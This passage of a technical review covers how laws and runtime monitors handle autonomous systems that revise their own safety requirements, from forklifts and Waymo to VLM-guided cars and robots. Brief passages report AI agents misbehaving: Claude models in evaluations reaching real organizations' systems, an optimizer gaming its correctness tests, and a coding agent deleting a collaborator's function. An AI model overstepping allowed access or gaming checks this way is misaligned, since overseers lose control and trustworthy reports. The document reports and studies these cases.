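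None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. The amendment did not change Articles 3(23) and 43(4).

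The amendment also kept an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply. With some exceptions for public authorities, these systems remain exempt until their design changes significantly. An older system that revised itself could therefore lose its exemption if the revision counted as a significant design change. It is unclear from the text whether a new threshold would count.

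### Machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers equipment such as factory robots and driverless forklifts and addresses self-revision more directly. Annex III contains the safety requirements for a machine's design. Under Section 1.2.1, on control systems, the manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules", whether by the machine or by its operators, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. The ban explicitly includes the period when a machine is learning.

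A safety function eliminates or reduces a risk. Suppose a driverless forklift stops whenever its scanner detects a person within 3 meters. The forklift may learn a faster route through the warehouse, but it may not learn to wait until a person is within 2 meters if someone could get hurt as a result, however much time that would save. Learning to stop at 4 meters would usually comply with the condition about hazards, but the manufacturer would still have to check that more frequent stops did not create a new danger, such as a load sliding off.

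Section 1.2.1 adds duties for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The control system must allow recording of data on safety-related decisions by its safety software, and someone must keep those data for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

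The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, which can show which limits were in force at a given time. The manufacturer must also assess foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behavior, so it cannot wait until the machine is in use to discover the risks of learning.

An outside body has to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, according to a summary by the European Parliament. That is stricter than the AI Act's rule for recruitment software, which lets providers assess their own products.

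The Machinery Regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also call for certain physical or protective measures, such as new guards that require changes to the safety control system. A software change that raised the risk without calling for any such measure would fall outside the definition. The ban in section 1.2.1 would still apply to it, and the ban is the more important rule for a machine that revises itself.

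The Machinery Regulation takes effect on January 20, 2027, so in December 2026 manufacturers still work under a directive from 2006. That directive already forbids uncontrolled changes to a machine's parameters where these could be dangerous. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements relevant to AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should then, in principle, not have to assess the same AI component separately under two laws.

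### Automated vehicles

The Machinery Regulation excludes road vehicles, which have their own rules. A central part of any approval for an automated car is its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive. The domain might include motorways in daylight and exclude snow. The manufacturer generally proposes the domain, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

United Nations Regulation No. 157 follows this pattern for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The manufacturer declares the conditions in which its system can work, and a national approval authority examines the evidence. The system must detect when the car is about to leave those conditions and prompt the driver to take over. If the manufacturer later modifies an approved vehicle type, it must notify the authority, which decides whether the modification needs a new approval. A companion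 rule, Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to assess whether each software update affects the approval. It defines an update as a "package" used to upgrade the software, so a limit that the car worked out for itself, rather than received from the manufacturer, fits that definition poorly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits for driverless cars. A manufacturer describes its cars' operational design domain in its application and certifies that the cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain. The manufacturer needs the DMV's approval to widen the domain, for instance by adding freeways. The DMV can also narrow the domain, as it did for Waymo, the state's largest driverless taxi operator, on November 11, 2026.

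*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports two incidents behind the order. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, and called this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents at the Highway 101 site had caused no collisions or injuries.

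California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The order changed Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the order stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

The order kept the requirement that a car stay out of closed lanes, but barred the cars from freeways, where they had failed to meet it. A narrower order might have barred them only from freeways with active construction, which would have allowed most freeway trips to continue. But if the cars had to recognize each closure themselves, that order would have relied on the ability that had failed. An operational design domain is useful as a safety limit only if the car, or someone supervising it, can tell where it ends. A ban on all freeways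 is crude, but a map is enough to enforce it.

Waymo then stopped its freeway service outside California too, although the DMV has no authority there. It had been using freeways in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). An operator can narrow its own domain at once, but in California it cannot restore the freeways until the DMV agrees. An automated system could sensibly follow the same rule, with freedom to withdraw from conditions it handles badly but a need for permission to return.

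### A shorter following distance under each set of rules

Suppose a driving system is approved to follow the vehicle ahead at a distance of 2 seconds, or about 33 meters at 60 kilometers per hour. It infers from its records of dry-road braking that 1.5 seconds is enough, and starts following at 25 meters. The system has weakened its requirement without leaving its operational design domain, since it still drives on the same roads in the same weather.

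On a public road, only the vehicle rules would apply directly. The FDA's plans are for medical devices, and the AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation. The Machinery Regulation would apply if the system drove a forklift in a warehouse. The table's entries for the FDA and the AI Act therefore show how the change would be treated under their principles.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of the change from 2 to 1.5 seconds |
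|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | In use | Allowed if the plan includes it and it passes the agreed tests. Otherwise it probably needs a new application. |
| EU AI Act | High-risk requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Allowed if the provider determined it in advance at the first assessment. Otherwise it needs a new assessment if it affects compliance. |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | Forbidden if it could lead to a hazardous situation. |
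| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force | Forbidden at 60 km/h, where the minimum is 1.6 seconds. |
| California | In force | No fixed minimum. The DMV can restrict the permit if the cars prove dangerous. |

Under the FDA's plans and the AI Act, whether a change is allowed depends mainly on whether someone foresaw it. A manufacturer that wanted room to change a requirement later would ask for it at the start. It might propose a range of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds on dry roads, and the braking tests that the system must pass before it uses a value below 2. The FDA would review this proposal before the product went on sale, but under the AI Act the provider might be the only one to review it.

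Predicting a change does less to justify it under the Machinery Regulation. Even if the manufacturer had predicted that the forklift would learn to follow more closely, the forklift could not do so where this would endanger someone. The manufacturer would have to show in its risk assessment that 1.5 seconds was safe and set that as the limit from the beginning. The forklift could then move between 1.5 and 2 seconds, but it could not learn a new limit by itself.

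The UN regulation sets the minimum gap itself instead of leaving it to the manufacturer. At 60 kilometers per hour, the gap must be at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 meters. A system that shortened its gap to 1.7 seconds would still meet that minimum, although the manufacturer might have to notify the approval authority. A fixed minimum is easy to check, but it can't be adjusted for better brakes or a drier road until governments amend the regulation.

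California's approach is the most flexible and relies most on reacting to incidents. Its traffic law forbids drivers to follow more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", a phrase open to Chopra's objection to indefinite requirements. The rule on widening the operational design domain would not cover the change in following distance either, because the domain stays the same. The DMV could respond to a series of near-collisions as it did to the construction incidents, but other drivers would already have been exposed to the risk.

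Under all of these rules, the system's own conclusion that 1.5 seconds is safe does not count as approval. A regulator, an assessor or the manufacturer must have accepted the value, or a way of testing it, beforehand. Most of the rules don't specify whether anyone must also consent when the car shortens its following distance. They also contain little or nothing about who made the change. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both place new duties on a person or company that substantially modifies someone else's product, but here no other person or company has modified the car. The natural reading is that the manufacturer remains responsible, because it built a system that could change its own following distance.

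## Detecting that a requirement no longer fits

Permission to change a requirement is of little use to a system that cannot detect when the requirement no longer fits. Suppose a hospital robot must deliver each meal within ten minutes of collecting it, so that patients get hot food. A domain assumption may fail because the designers counted on two working lifts and one has broken down. The robot may miss the limit more often, with late deliveries rising from 2% to 10%. Or it may meet the limit without achieving the limit's purpose, because the kitchen now leaves meals on a counter for half an hour before the robot collects them.

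Cold meals that arrive on time are the hardest of these problems to detect. The designers chose a ten-minute delivery limit as a measurable substitute for hot food, so a monitor that checks only the requirement will show success even when the food is cold. To find the problem, someone has to measure the food's temperature or ask the patients.

### Checking domain assumptions

The main advantage of monitoring an assumption is early warning. In Jackson's lift, a monitor that measured how far the car coasts could raise an alarm when the distance reached 9 inches instead of the assumed 8. The car would then be stopping only three-quarters of an inch above the floor, so engineers could replace the worn brake before the step became dangerous. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends a monitor for each consequential assumption for this reason. It also warns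 that monitors derived from the same documents as the software may share those documents' omissions, which would include the 8-inch coast if nobody had written it down.

An alarm also needs a planned response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who confirms or resolves the problem. For the lift, the assumption might be the 8-inch coast, the signal a position reading at every stop, and the threshold 9 inches. The response might be to withdraw the lift from service before its next trip, with the maintenance engineer confirming or resolving the problem.

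Some assumptions are about quantities that no sensor measures. Engineers can often estimate such a quantity from a model and other measurements, within limits set by noise and errors in the model (Gopinath, *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, 2026). But the model may also have stopped fitting, so a monitor should be able to return "unknown" as well as "holds" and "violated". According to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically show only whether a constraint has been violated, without a probability of failure. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) combines the confidence of several monitors, each checking a different assumption, into one figure. If a requirement depends on ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%.

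Monitors can also be too strict and raise alarms over harmless deviations. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) addresses this by computing the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on a neural network's outputs under which the rest of the system still has the required property. The monitor then checks the outputs against that condition at runtime.

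AI agents often carry on after an assumption has failed. Krentsel and colleagues describe three evaluation runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and accessed the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They had no requirement to stop if their surroundings contradicted the instructions.

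In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well coding agents cope when conditions change during a task. They saved each agent's work partway through and had the agent continue from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a relevant change. The strongest of the 17 agents, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed continuations but only 25% of the changed ones. When a tool or session changed, or earlier evidence went out of date, no agent succeeded in both continuations of a pair.

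Failure to notice the change explains only part of this. Huang and colleagues told five of the agents about the change, gave them the current state and removed the earlier dialogue. Paired success rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but no agent exceeded 18%.

### Watching robustness fall

Falling robustness can also be a warning sign before the system misses a requirement. Suppose the underwater vehicle, which must come within 10 meters of the pipe, gets as close as 4 meters on one run, 7 on the next and 9.5 on the third. All three runs satisfy the requirement, but robustness has fallen from 6 to 3 to 0.5.

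That calculation needs a distance in meters, which a robot with only a camera may not have. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, compare images instead. A pretrained model converts each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. The engineer supplies reference images, for example of an object that the gripper has not grasped, and requires each new image to stay within a set distance of the nearest reference. In their example the allowed distance is 0.409, and four successive images are at distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, which leaves margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019. The last image shows the object in the gripper.

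Their monitor raises an alert only when robustness turns negative. A designer who wanted to use declining robustness as a warning would have to set the alarm above zero, which would cause more false alarms. Calibration involves a similar tradeoff. With a more cautious threshold in a simulated navigation task, the monitor detected 93% of true arrivals at a goal, up from 83%, but only 79% of its detections were correct, down from 87%. The method also depends on the model being able to distinguish between situations. In a block-sorting task, its F1 score, which combines those two shares and equals 1 for a perfect monitor, was only 0.59.

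### Leaving the design domain and meeting unfamiliar inputs

A domain monitor checks measured conditions against the operational design domain. An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the data used to train a model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the car's perception model may have been trained on too few examples to recognize it.

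In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of monitor on a model that locates the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 more, which showed 79 other runways. By a strict standard of accuracy, the model was wrong on 20% of the test images.

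The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, such as whether it was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. The out-of-distribution detector checked four simple properties of each image, including its brightness and how many edges it contained. The researchers added a model-scope monitor, which compared the model's internal signals with those that accompanied correct detections in training. The table restates their results per 1,000 images, and its last column shows how many errors a monitor would catch on average by rejecting the same number of images at random.

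| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model-scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

On these images, the domain monitor and the out-of-distribution detector were barely better than chance at finding errors. The model-scope monitor did about twice as well as chance but missed four errors in five. Together the three caught nearly half the errors, but they discarded 311 correct results per 1,000. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so much are not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

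This is partly an unfair test of a domain monitor, which is meant to detect conditions that nobody approved, whether or not the model handles them well. But even for that purpose the monitor was incomplete, because it could not check the domain's requirement for clear daylight without weather readings, which the data did not include.

A second experiment degraded the images with fog, noise, blur and glare. With the strongest brightening, the out-of-distribution detector caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. On normal images it had rejected only 19%, so the increase is useful for detecting that conditions have changed, even though the detector can no longer judge single images. It missed other changes, such as a medium level of "frosted" blur, which nearly doubled the model's errors, from 202 to 386 per 1,000 images, while the detector still rejected only 19%. The model-scope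 monitor failed on different images. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 47 errors per 1,000 images and missed 769.

No check on inputs can detect a change that leaves them the same. If a car's brakes wear out, its camera still records the same dry road, but a following distance of 2 seconds may no longer be enough. An alarm shows only that something is unfamiliar, and someone must still work out whether the requirement, the system or the sensor is at fault.

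### Counting failures with a cumulative sum

One late meal is weak evidence of a problem, because 2% of the robot's deliveries were late even under normal conditions. A cumulative-sum test adds up evidence from many deliveries on whether the rate of late deliveries is still 2% or has risen to 10%.

A failure is five times as likely if the failure rate has risen from 2% to 10%, so each failure adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 to a running sum. A success is slightly less likely if the rate has risen, so each success adds ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085. The sum never falls below zero, which prevents a long run of successful deliveries from masking a later decline. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches 6.

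At a failure rate of 2%, the average change per delivery, before applying the floor at zero, is

0.02 × 1.61 + 0.98 × (−0.085) ≈ −0.051

so the sum keeps returning to zero. At a rate of 10% it is

0.10 × 1.61 + 0.90 × (−0.085) ≈ 0.084

and the sum takes roughly 6 / 0.084 ≈ 71 deliveries to reach 6. This is an approximation: the floor at zero shortens the delay a little, and the last failure usually carries the sum past 6, which lengthens it. A bad streak triggers the alarm much sooner, since four failures in nine deliveries are enough.

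A lower threshold gives a faster alarm but more false ones. These are approximate averages:

| Threshold | Deliveries before the alarm, once the rate is 10% | Deliveries between false alarms, while the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47 | 1,750 |
| 6 | 71 | 13,000 |
| 8 | 95 | 100,000 |

Each extra point on the threshold delays a true alarm by about 12 deliveries and makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. For a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day, a threshold of 6 means a delay of a day and a half and a false alarm about every 260 days. A hospital group with 100 such robots would get a false alarm every two or three days, so it might prefer a threshold of 8.

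About seven meals arrive late before the alarm sounds, which is tolerable but would not be if each failure were a collision. When failures are dangerous, the test should count milder, more frequent events, such as robustness falling below a chosen margin.

The test is also tuned to a particular rise in the failure rate. If the rate only doubles, to 4%, the average change per delivery is still negative, at −0.017, and the alarm may not sound for a very long time. A second test tuned to a rise from 2% to 4% would detect this, but would need about 750 deliveries with a threshold of 6. As in Chu and Garlan's experiments, the limit used for scoring must also stay fixed, even if the robot extends the limit it works to.

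### When the requirement is met but its purpose fails

Software can pass its checks while defeating their purpose. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI optimizer that had to speed up a data store. It reported a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing the data. Nobody had thought to require that the data store keep whatever its users put in.

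A mid-task change can create the same gap. In one case Huang and colleagues examined, a collaborator added a new function to a program while an agent was fixing a bug in it. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it. All 39 original tests passed because they predated the function. Huang and colleagues detected the loss only because they had written a separate check for whether the collaborator's work survived.

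Vehicles need such separate checks too. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers faulty mission commands that send a car into a restricted zone. These may not cause a collision, so a monitor that only guards against collisions would miss them. In randomized tests, adding a mission monitor improved mission success compared with monitoring only the vehicle's safety.

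When nobody can directly measure whether a system is serving its purpose, people's reactions may serve as a substitute. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) proposes an index for care systems that rises when a person responds slowly, refuses prompts or abandons a task. The index doesn't use the sensors that monitor the surroundings, so it still works if they freeze. In 100 simulated runs with frozen sensors, 96% ended in an undetected failure when the monitor relied on sensors alone, and none did when it included the index.

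However, the simulator made the user resist at 70% of the time steps, and the index counts resistance. The result therefore shows that the index responds to resistance as designed, but not that real patients resist when care is failing. A confused patient might accept harmful care without complaint.

### What a system's own record cannot settle

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that some failures cannot be detected by any monitor that reads only the system's own record. The record includes everything the system can read, such as its inputs, outputs, code and logs. They focus on drift, where the goal a system actually pursues departs from the one a responsible person or institution set. To certify the absence of drift, a monitor must answer "no drift" in every permitted run without drift, and in no others.

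The proof has two premises:

- **A1:** Two permitted runs can have identical records even though one contains drift and the other does not.
- **A2:** The monitor's answer depends only on the record and on fixed settings.

By A2, the monitor gives the same answer for both runs. By A1, the correct answers differ, so the monitor is wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help.

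A1 is the substantive assumption in the proof. A2 only defines what it means to confine a monitor to the record, and the remaining step is that identical inputs produce identical outputs. Whether the result applies to a particular system depends on whether the pair of runs described in A1 exists, which Li and colleagues say must be established for each deployment. In their example, a coding agent must update one service but reaches it through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service and every response looks the same, the agent's record cannot reveal the mistake, but an authenticated identity for the service would.

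The same reasoning applies to requirements. The controller of Jackson's lift records its motor commands and the signal from a sensor below the floor. That record can be identical whether the car coasts 8 inches or 12, so no analysis of it can show that passengers face a step. A second sensor at floor level makes the records differ, so an automatic monitor can detect the fault.

The proposition therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, which calls human judgment a "structural requirement" of autonomous AI. It shows that some information must come from outside the existing record, but a sensor or a database may be able to supply it. Li and colleagues accept that machines can perform validated checks. They base their case for human judgment on a separate claim, that only people or institutions have the authority to set and revise the goal.

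The proposition also rules out only error-free certification. Li and colleagues accept that statistical monitoring can detect unusual behavior in the record, and that it can support guarantees about drift when combined with reliable reference labels and a sound sampling plan. The hospital could obtain such labels by measuring the temperature of randomly chosen meals on arrival. If 5% or more of all meals were cold, the chance of finding 59 sampled meals all hot would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So 59 hot meals in a row would be good evidence that fewer than 5% were cold, which no analysis of delivery times could provide.

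That evidence goes out of date as soon as the kitchen changes its routine, so the sampling has to continue. The hospital could run the cumulative-sum test on the temperatures as well. If it sampled ten meals a day, the test would take about a week to detect a rise in cold meals from 2% to 10%.

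## Using a perception model to read the scene

A car that drives onto snow has a few seconds to detect the problem, whereas a hospital can take a week to discover that its meals are arriving cold. By the time the car's wheels slip, it is already going too fast. Human drivers avoid this by looking ahead and slowing down when they see snow. A perception model, which turns camera images into statements about the scene, might let a machine do the same. Many recent systems use a vision-language model (VLM), a perception model that takes images and text as input and outputs text.

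In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a simulated car. Its VLM labels the driving conditions, and the labels set the limits within which an ordinary controller steers and brakes.

### From labels to limits

Every 2 seconds, the VLM receives an image from the front camera and picks one label in each of four categories:

- road surface: dry, wet or snow
- weather: clear, heavy rain or dense fog
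- time of day: day or night
- artificial lighting: none, partial or strong

Yang and colleagues ask the VLM for labels because VLMs are better at distinguishing categories than at estimating numbers. A fixed table then converts the road surface label into a friction coefficient, μ, of 0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow. The other labels each have a score between 0 and 1, and the average of these scores is a visibility index, o. The average includes lighting only at night. The index is 1 on a clear day, 0.83 on a clear night with strong lighting, and 0.5 on a rainy night with partial lighting. A weakness of averaging is that the index cannot fall below 0.5 during the day, however thick the fog, because daylight scores 1.

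The controller recalculates steering and braking 20 times a second, so it uses each set of labels for about 40 steps. Its first limit is on force, because braking and cornering share whatever grip the tires have:

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here aₓ is the car's acceleration or braking, a_y is its sideways acceleration in a bend, and g is gravity, 9.81 m/s². On a dry road μg is 7.8 m/s², so a car cornering at 1.5 m/s² can still brake at 7.7 m/s². On snow μg is only 2.0 m/s², and the same bend leaves 1.3 m/s² for braking, so the controller slows the car before it reaches a bend when the label is "snow".

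The second limit is the following distance. It comes from responsibility-sensitive safety, a published set of rules for keeping gaps that prevent collisions under worst-case assumptions. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating for a moment before it reacts:

d = vρ + ½āρ² + (v + āρ)²/2b − v_L²/2b_L + m

In this formula v is the car's speed, ρ its response time and ā its acceleration during that time. The first two terms give the distance it covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance at a deceleration b, which is μg or the mechanical limit of the brakes, whichever is smaller. The fourth subtracts the stopping distance of the car ahead, which has speed v_L and brakes at b_L. The last term is a margin for poor visibility:

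m = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

The constants d₀ and τ set the size of the full margin, and α is at most 1. When α is below 1, a moderate loss of visibility adds a disproportionately large part of the margin, although Yang and colleagues write that it adds only a little. With α = 0.5, for example, a drop in o from 1 to 0.83 adds 41% of the full margin. Their measurements fit the formula better than the description. The average gap behind a car at constant speed was 24 meters on a clear day, 39 on a well-lit night and 48 on an unlit one, so most of the widening came with the first, mild loss of visibility.

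A third limit keeps the car from drifting out of its lane.

The labels allow only 36 combinations of conditions, and a reviewer could calculate the limits for each in advance. In that respect, the car is applying a rule, not revising a requirement. But no reviewer could list the images that the VLM will label as snow. As in Zavala and colleagues' windshield-wiper example, the software has learned from data when each version of the requirement applies.

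### Results in simulation

Yang and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator, at 40 to 60 km/h on a city map and 70 to 90 km/h on a map with highways. They ran each of 66 scenarios three times, for 198 runs. In 18 scenarios, the car drove alone on a dry, wet or snowy road. In 30, it followed a car at constant speed in varying visibility, and in the other 18, the car ahead braked hard to a stop.

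The table shows how many emergency-braking runs succeeded, meaning the car stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance. The wet runs took place on a rainy night with partial lighting, and the snow runs on a clear night with strong lighting.

| Controller | Dry (of 18) | Wet (of 18) | Snow (of 18) | Total (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 18 | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| VLM adjusts speed and gap, but no friction limit | 18 | 14 | 9 | 41 |
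| Fixed limits for a dry road and clear day | 18 | 17 | 9 | 44 |
| Limits adapt to visibility only | 18 | 18 | 9 | 45 |
| Limits adapt to friction only | 18 | 17 | 18 | 53 |
| Limits adapt to both (VLM-CASE) | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

VLM-CASE succeeded in all 54 runs, while the same controller with fixed limits succeeded in 81.5%. On snow, the improvement came entirely from the friction value. The car with fixed limits usually had enough room to stop, but it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed and slid out of its lane. On the wet road, a longer gap let the car brake gently and keep some grip for steering. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two adaptations complement each other, but the evidence that friction alone is not enough is a single failed run on the wet road.

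When the car drove alone on snow, it completed 6 of 18 runs with fixed limits and all 18 with VLM-CASE, which slowed the car to an average of 44 km/h. Even then, the car came within 18 centimeters of the lane edge in an average run.

These results depend on accurate labels. The VLM is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model small enough to answer in just over a second. It got all four labels right on 42.5% of the test images before fine-tuning, and on 98.3% after Yang and colleagues trained it on 8,448 labeled images. Accuracy on the road surface alone rose from 84.5% to 99.4%. But the training and test images came from the same simulator, with the same artificial snow texture, so the test does not show how accurately the VLM would label real slush or wet asphalt in low sun.

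Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a real car would encounter different scenes and need friction values checked on real roads. They also note that a few categories cannot capture finer differences in conditions. Ice has no category, so the VLM has to classify an icy road as dry, wet or snowy, and the friction values for all three are probably too high for ice.

### The cost of a wrong label

The safety formulas protect the car only if the road has the friction that the table assigns to its label. In Jackson's terms this is a domain assumption, and it fails whenever the label is wrong.

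At 25 meters per second (90 km/h), the braking distance v²/2μg is about 40 meters on a dry road, 80 on a wet one and 159 on snow. If the VLM labels a snowy road as dry, the car follows about 120 meters closer than it would with the right label. Suppose an obstacle then appears 40 meters ahead, just far enough for a car on a dry road to stop. On snow, the car hits it at

√(25² − 2 × 1.96 × 40) ≈ 21.6 m/s

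so braking has removed only 13% of its speed.

Yang and colleagues did not directly test what happens when the controller receives a false label. The software checks only that the VLM's answer has the right format and uses permitted words, so it would accept "dry" for a wet road.

Their fixed-limit controller gives some idea of the effect, because it behaves as if the labels were always "dry" and "clear day". The version that adapts only to visibility more closely matches a wrong surface label, since everything else is correct. Each succeeded in 9 of the 18 braking runs on snow, so a label that stayed wrong might cause failure in about half of such emergencies.

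A brief error would matter less than a lasting one. The fine-tuned VLM mislabeled the surface in 0.57% of test images. At 1,800 readings an hour, that would mean about ten wrong labels an hour, each in force for 2 seconds. Most would do no harm if they were scattered along straight, empty roads. But the next image usually shows the same road in the same light, so one wrong label makes another more likely. The published accuracy figures are calculated image by image, so they don't measure how long errors last.

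### Inferring the constraints themselves

VLM-CASE can only choose among limits that someone has already worked out. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) describes a less restricted system called CORE. The robot starts with a general guideline, such as "follow pedestrian social norms", but no map or list of hazards, and infers from its camera images which places it must avoid. This is useful near a wet-floor sign, for example, because ordinary obstacle avoidance keeps a robot from hitting the sign but lets it drive across the wet floor around it.

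The first step is inference. A VLM names the objects and surfaces that matter for safety and combines each with one of four operators:

- ON marks a surface meant for travel, such as a sidewalk.
- NEAR marks an object that the robot might hit.
- AROUND marks the surroundings of something hazardous, such as a wet-floor sign, or of a person.
- BETWEEN marks an area that objects close off together, such as a line of traffic cones.

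The result is a list of safe and unsafe regions, with the VLM's reasoning. In a test on 100 images, requiring the VLM to give its reasoning raised its accuracy from 61% to 91% in identifying safe regions and from 77% to 85% in identifying unsafe ones.

The second step, grounding, turns this list into places on the floor. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to each named object. For AROUND, the software expands that area by a fixed number of pixels, so the width of the buffer in meters depends on how far away the object is. For BETWEEN, it fills in the space between the objects. It then uses depth measurements to transfer the regions to a map of 20-centimeter squares. The software adds safe and unsafe points from successive images to each square and treats the square as safe if at least half of its points are safe.

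The third step controls the robot's movement with a control barrier function, a number h that is positive wherever the robot is allowed to be. In CORE, h is the distance to the nearest unsafe boundary, and it may not shrink by more than 0.25h per second. A robot 2 meters from the boundary can approach it at up to 0.5 meters per second, and one 0.4 meters away at up to 0.1 meters per second. If the planned movement is too fast, the software substitutes the movement most similar to it that stays within this limit.

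This rule offers no protection against a hazard that the VLM has missed. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore add a probabilistic argument. Let r be the distance to the nearest undetected unsafe region, and define

D = c/(r + ℓ)

where c and ℓ are positive constants. D increases as the robot gets closer and reaches c/ℓ when the robot enters the region. Each new image is another chance to detect the region, which lowers the expected value of D. The robot has to collect enough images to keep that expected value at or below (δ − γ)c/ℓ. As long as the expected value does not grow over time, a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that D ever reaches c/ℓ to δ − γ. The allowance γ covers scenes that the VLM cannot read however many images it gets. The total risk is therefore at most δ.

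Ravichandran and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and γ to a third of that, so at least 90% of journeys should avoid unsafe regions. That figure depends on the accuracy of the detection rates, which they estimated from the same 100 images. The 90% figure also limits the robot's speed. The VLM takes about 4 seconds per image, and the robot uses only measurements from 3 to 7 meters away. At half a meter per second, it crosses that 4-meter band in 8 seconds, which is enough time for about two readings.

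CORE was tested in 60 trials in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of them, the planned route led into a hazard such as a coned-off area. CORE prevented 28 of these 30 violations and completed 29 of the 30 harmless routes. When a language model wrote the safety rules before the robot saw the scene, the robot prevented only 5 violations, and with obstacle avoidance alone it prevented none. On a real four-legged robot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 violations and completed 13 of 15 harmless routes.

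The failures included both missed hazards and false obstacles. In one hospital trial, the VLM identified a trash can and a table but missed the wet-floor sign. In other cases, errors in the depth measurements produced "ghost obstacles" that blocked a harmless route.

CORE comes much closer than VLM-CASE to revising its own requirements. A reviewer can approve the guideline, the four operators and the speed rule in advance, but not the constraints, because they do not exist until the robot is in front of the scene.

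### How far to trust a reading

Results on real images are less favorable than those from the simulator. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings from rain, sleet, snow and fog. One task was to judge whether an object was fully, partly or not at all visible to a given sensor. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that VLM-CASE builds on, was right 13.5% of the time without fine-tuning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, was right 54% of the time.

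Qwen3-VL-8B chose the cautious action in 99.5% of the questions about what to do in poor visibility, but a model that always chose caution would do just as well wherever caution is the right answer. Qwen3-VL-8B was right only 60% of the time about whether a proposed path was safe.

Fine-tuning helped, but less than in VLM-CASE. Yan and colleagues trained a related model partly on bad-weather recordings, which raised its accuracy on what the camera could see from 44% to 70%. This task is harder than choosing among three road surfaces, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that VLM-CASE's 98.3% is too much to expect on real roads.

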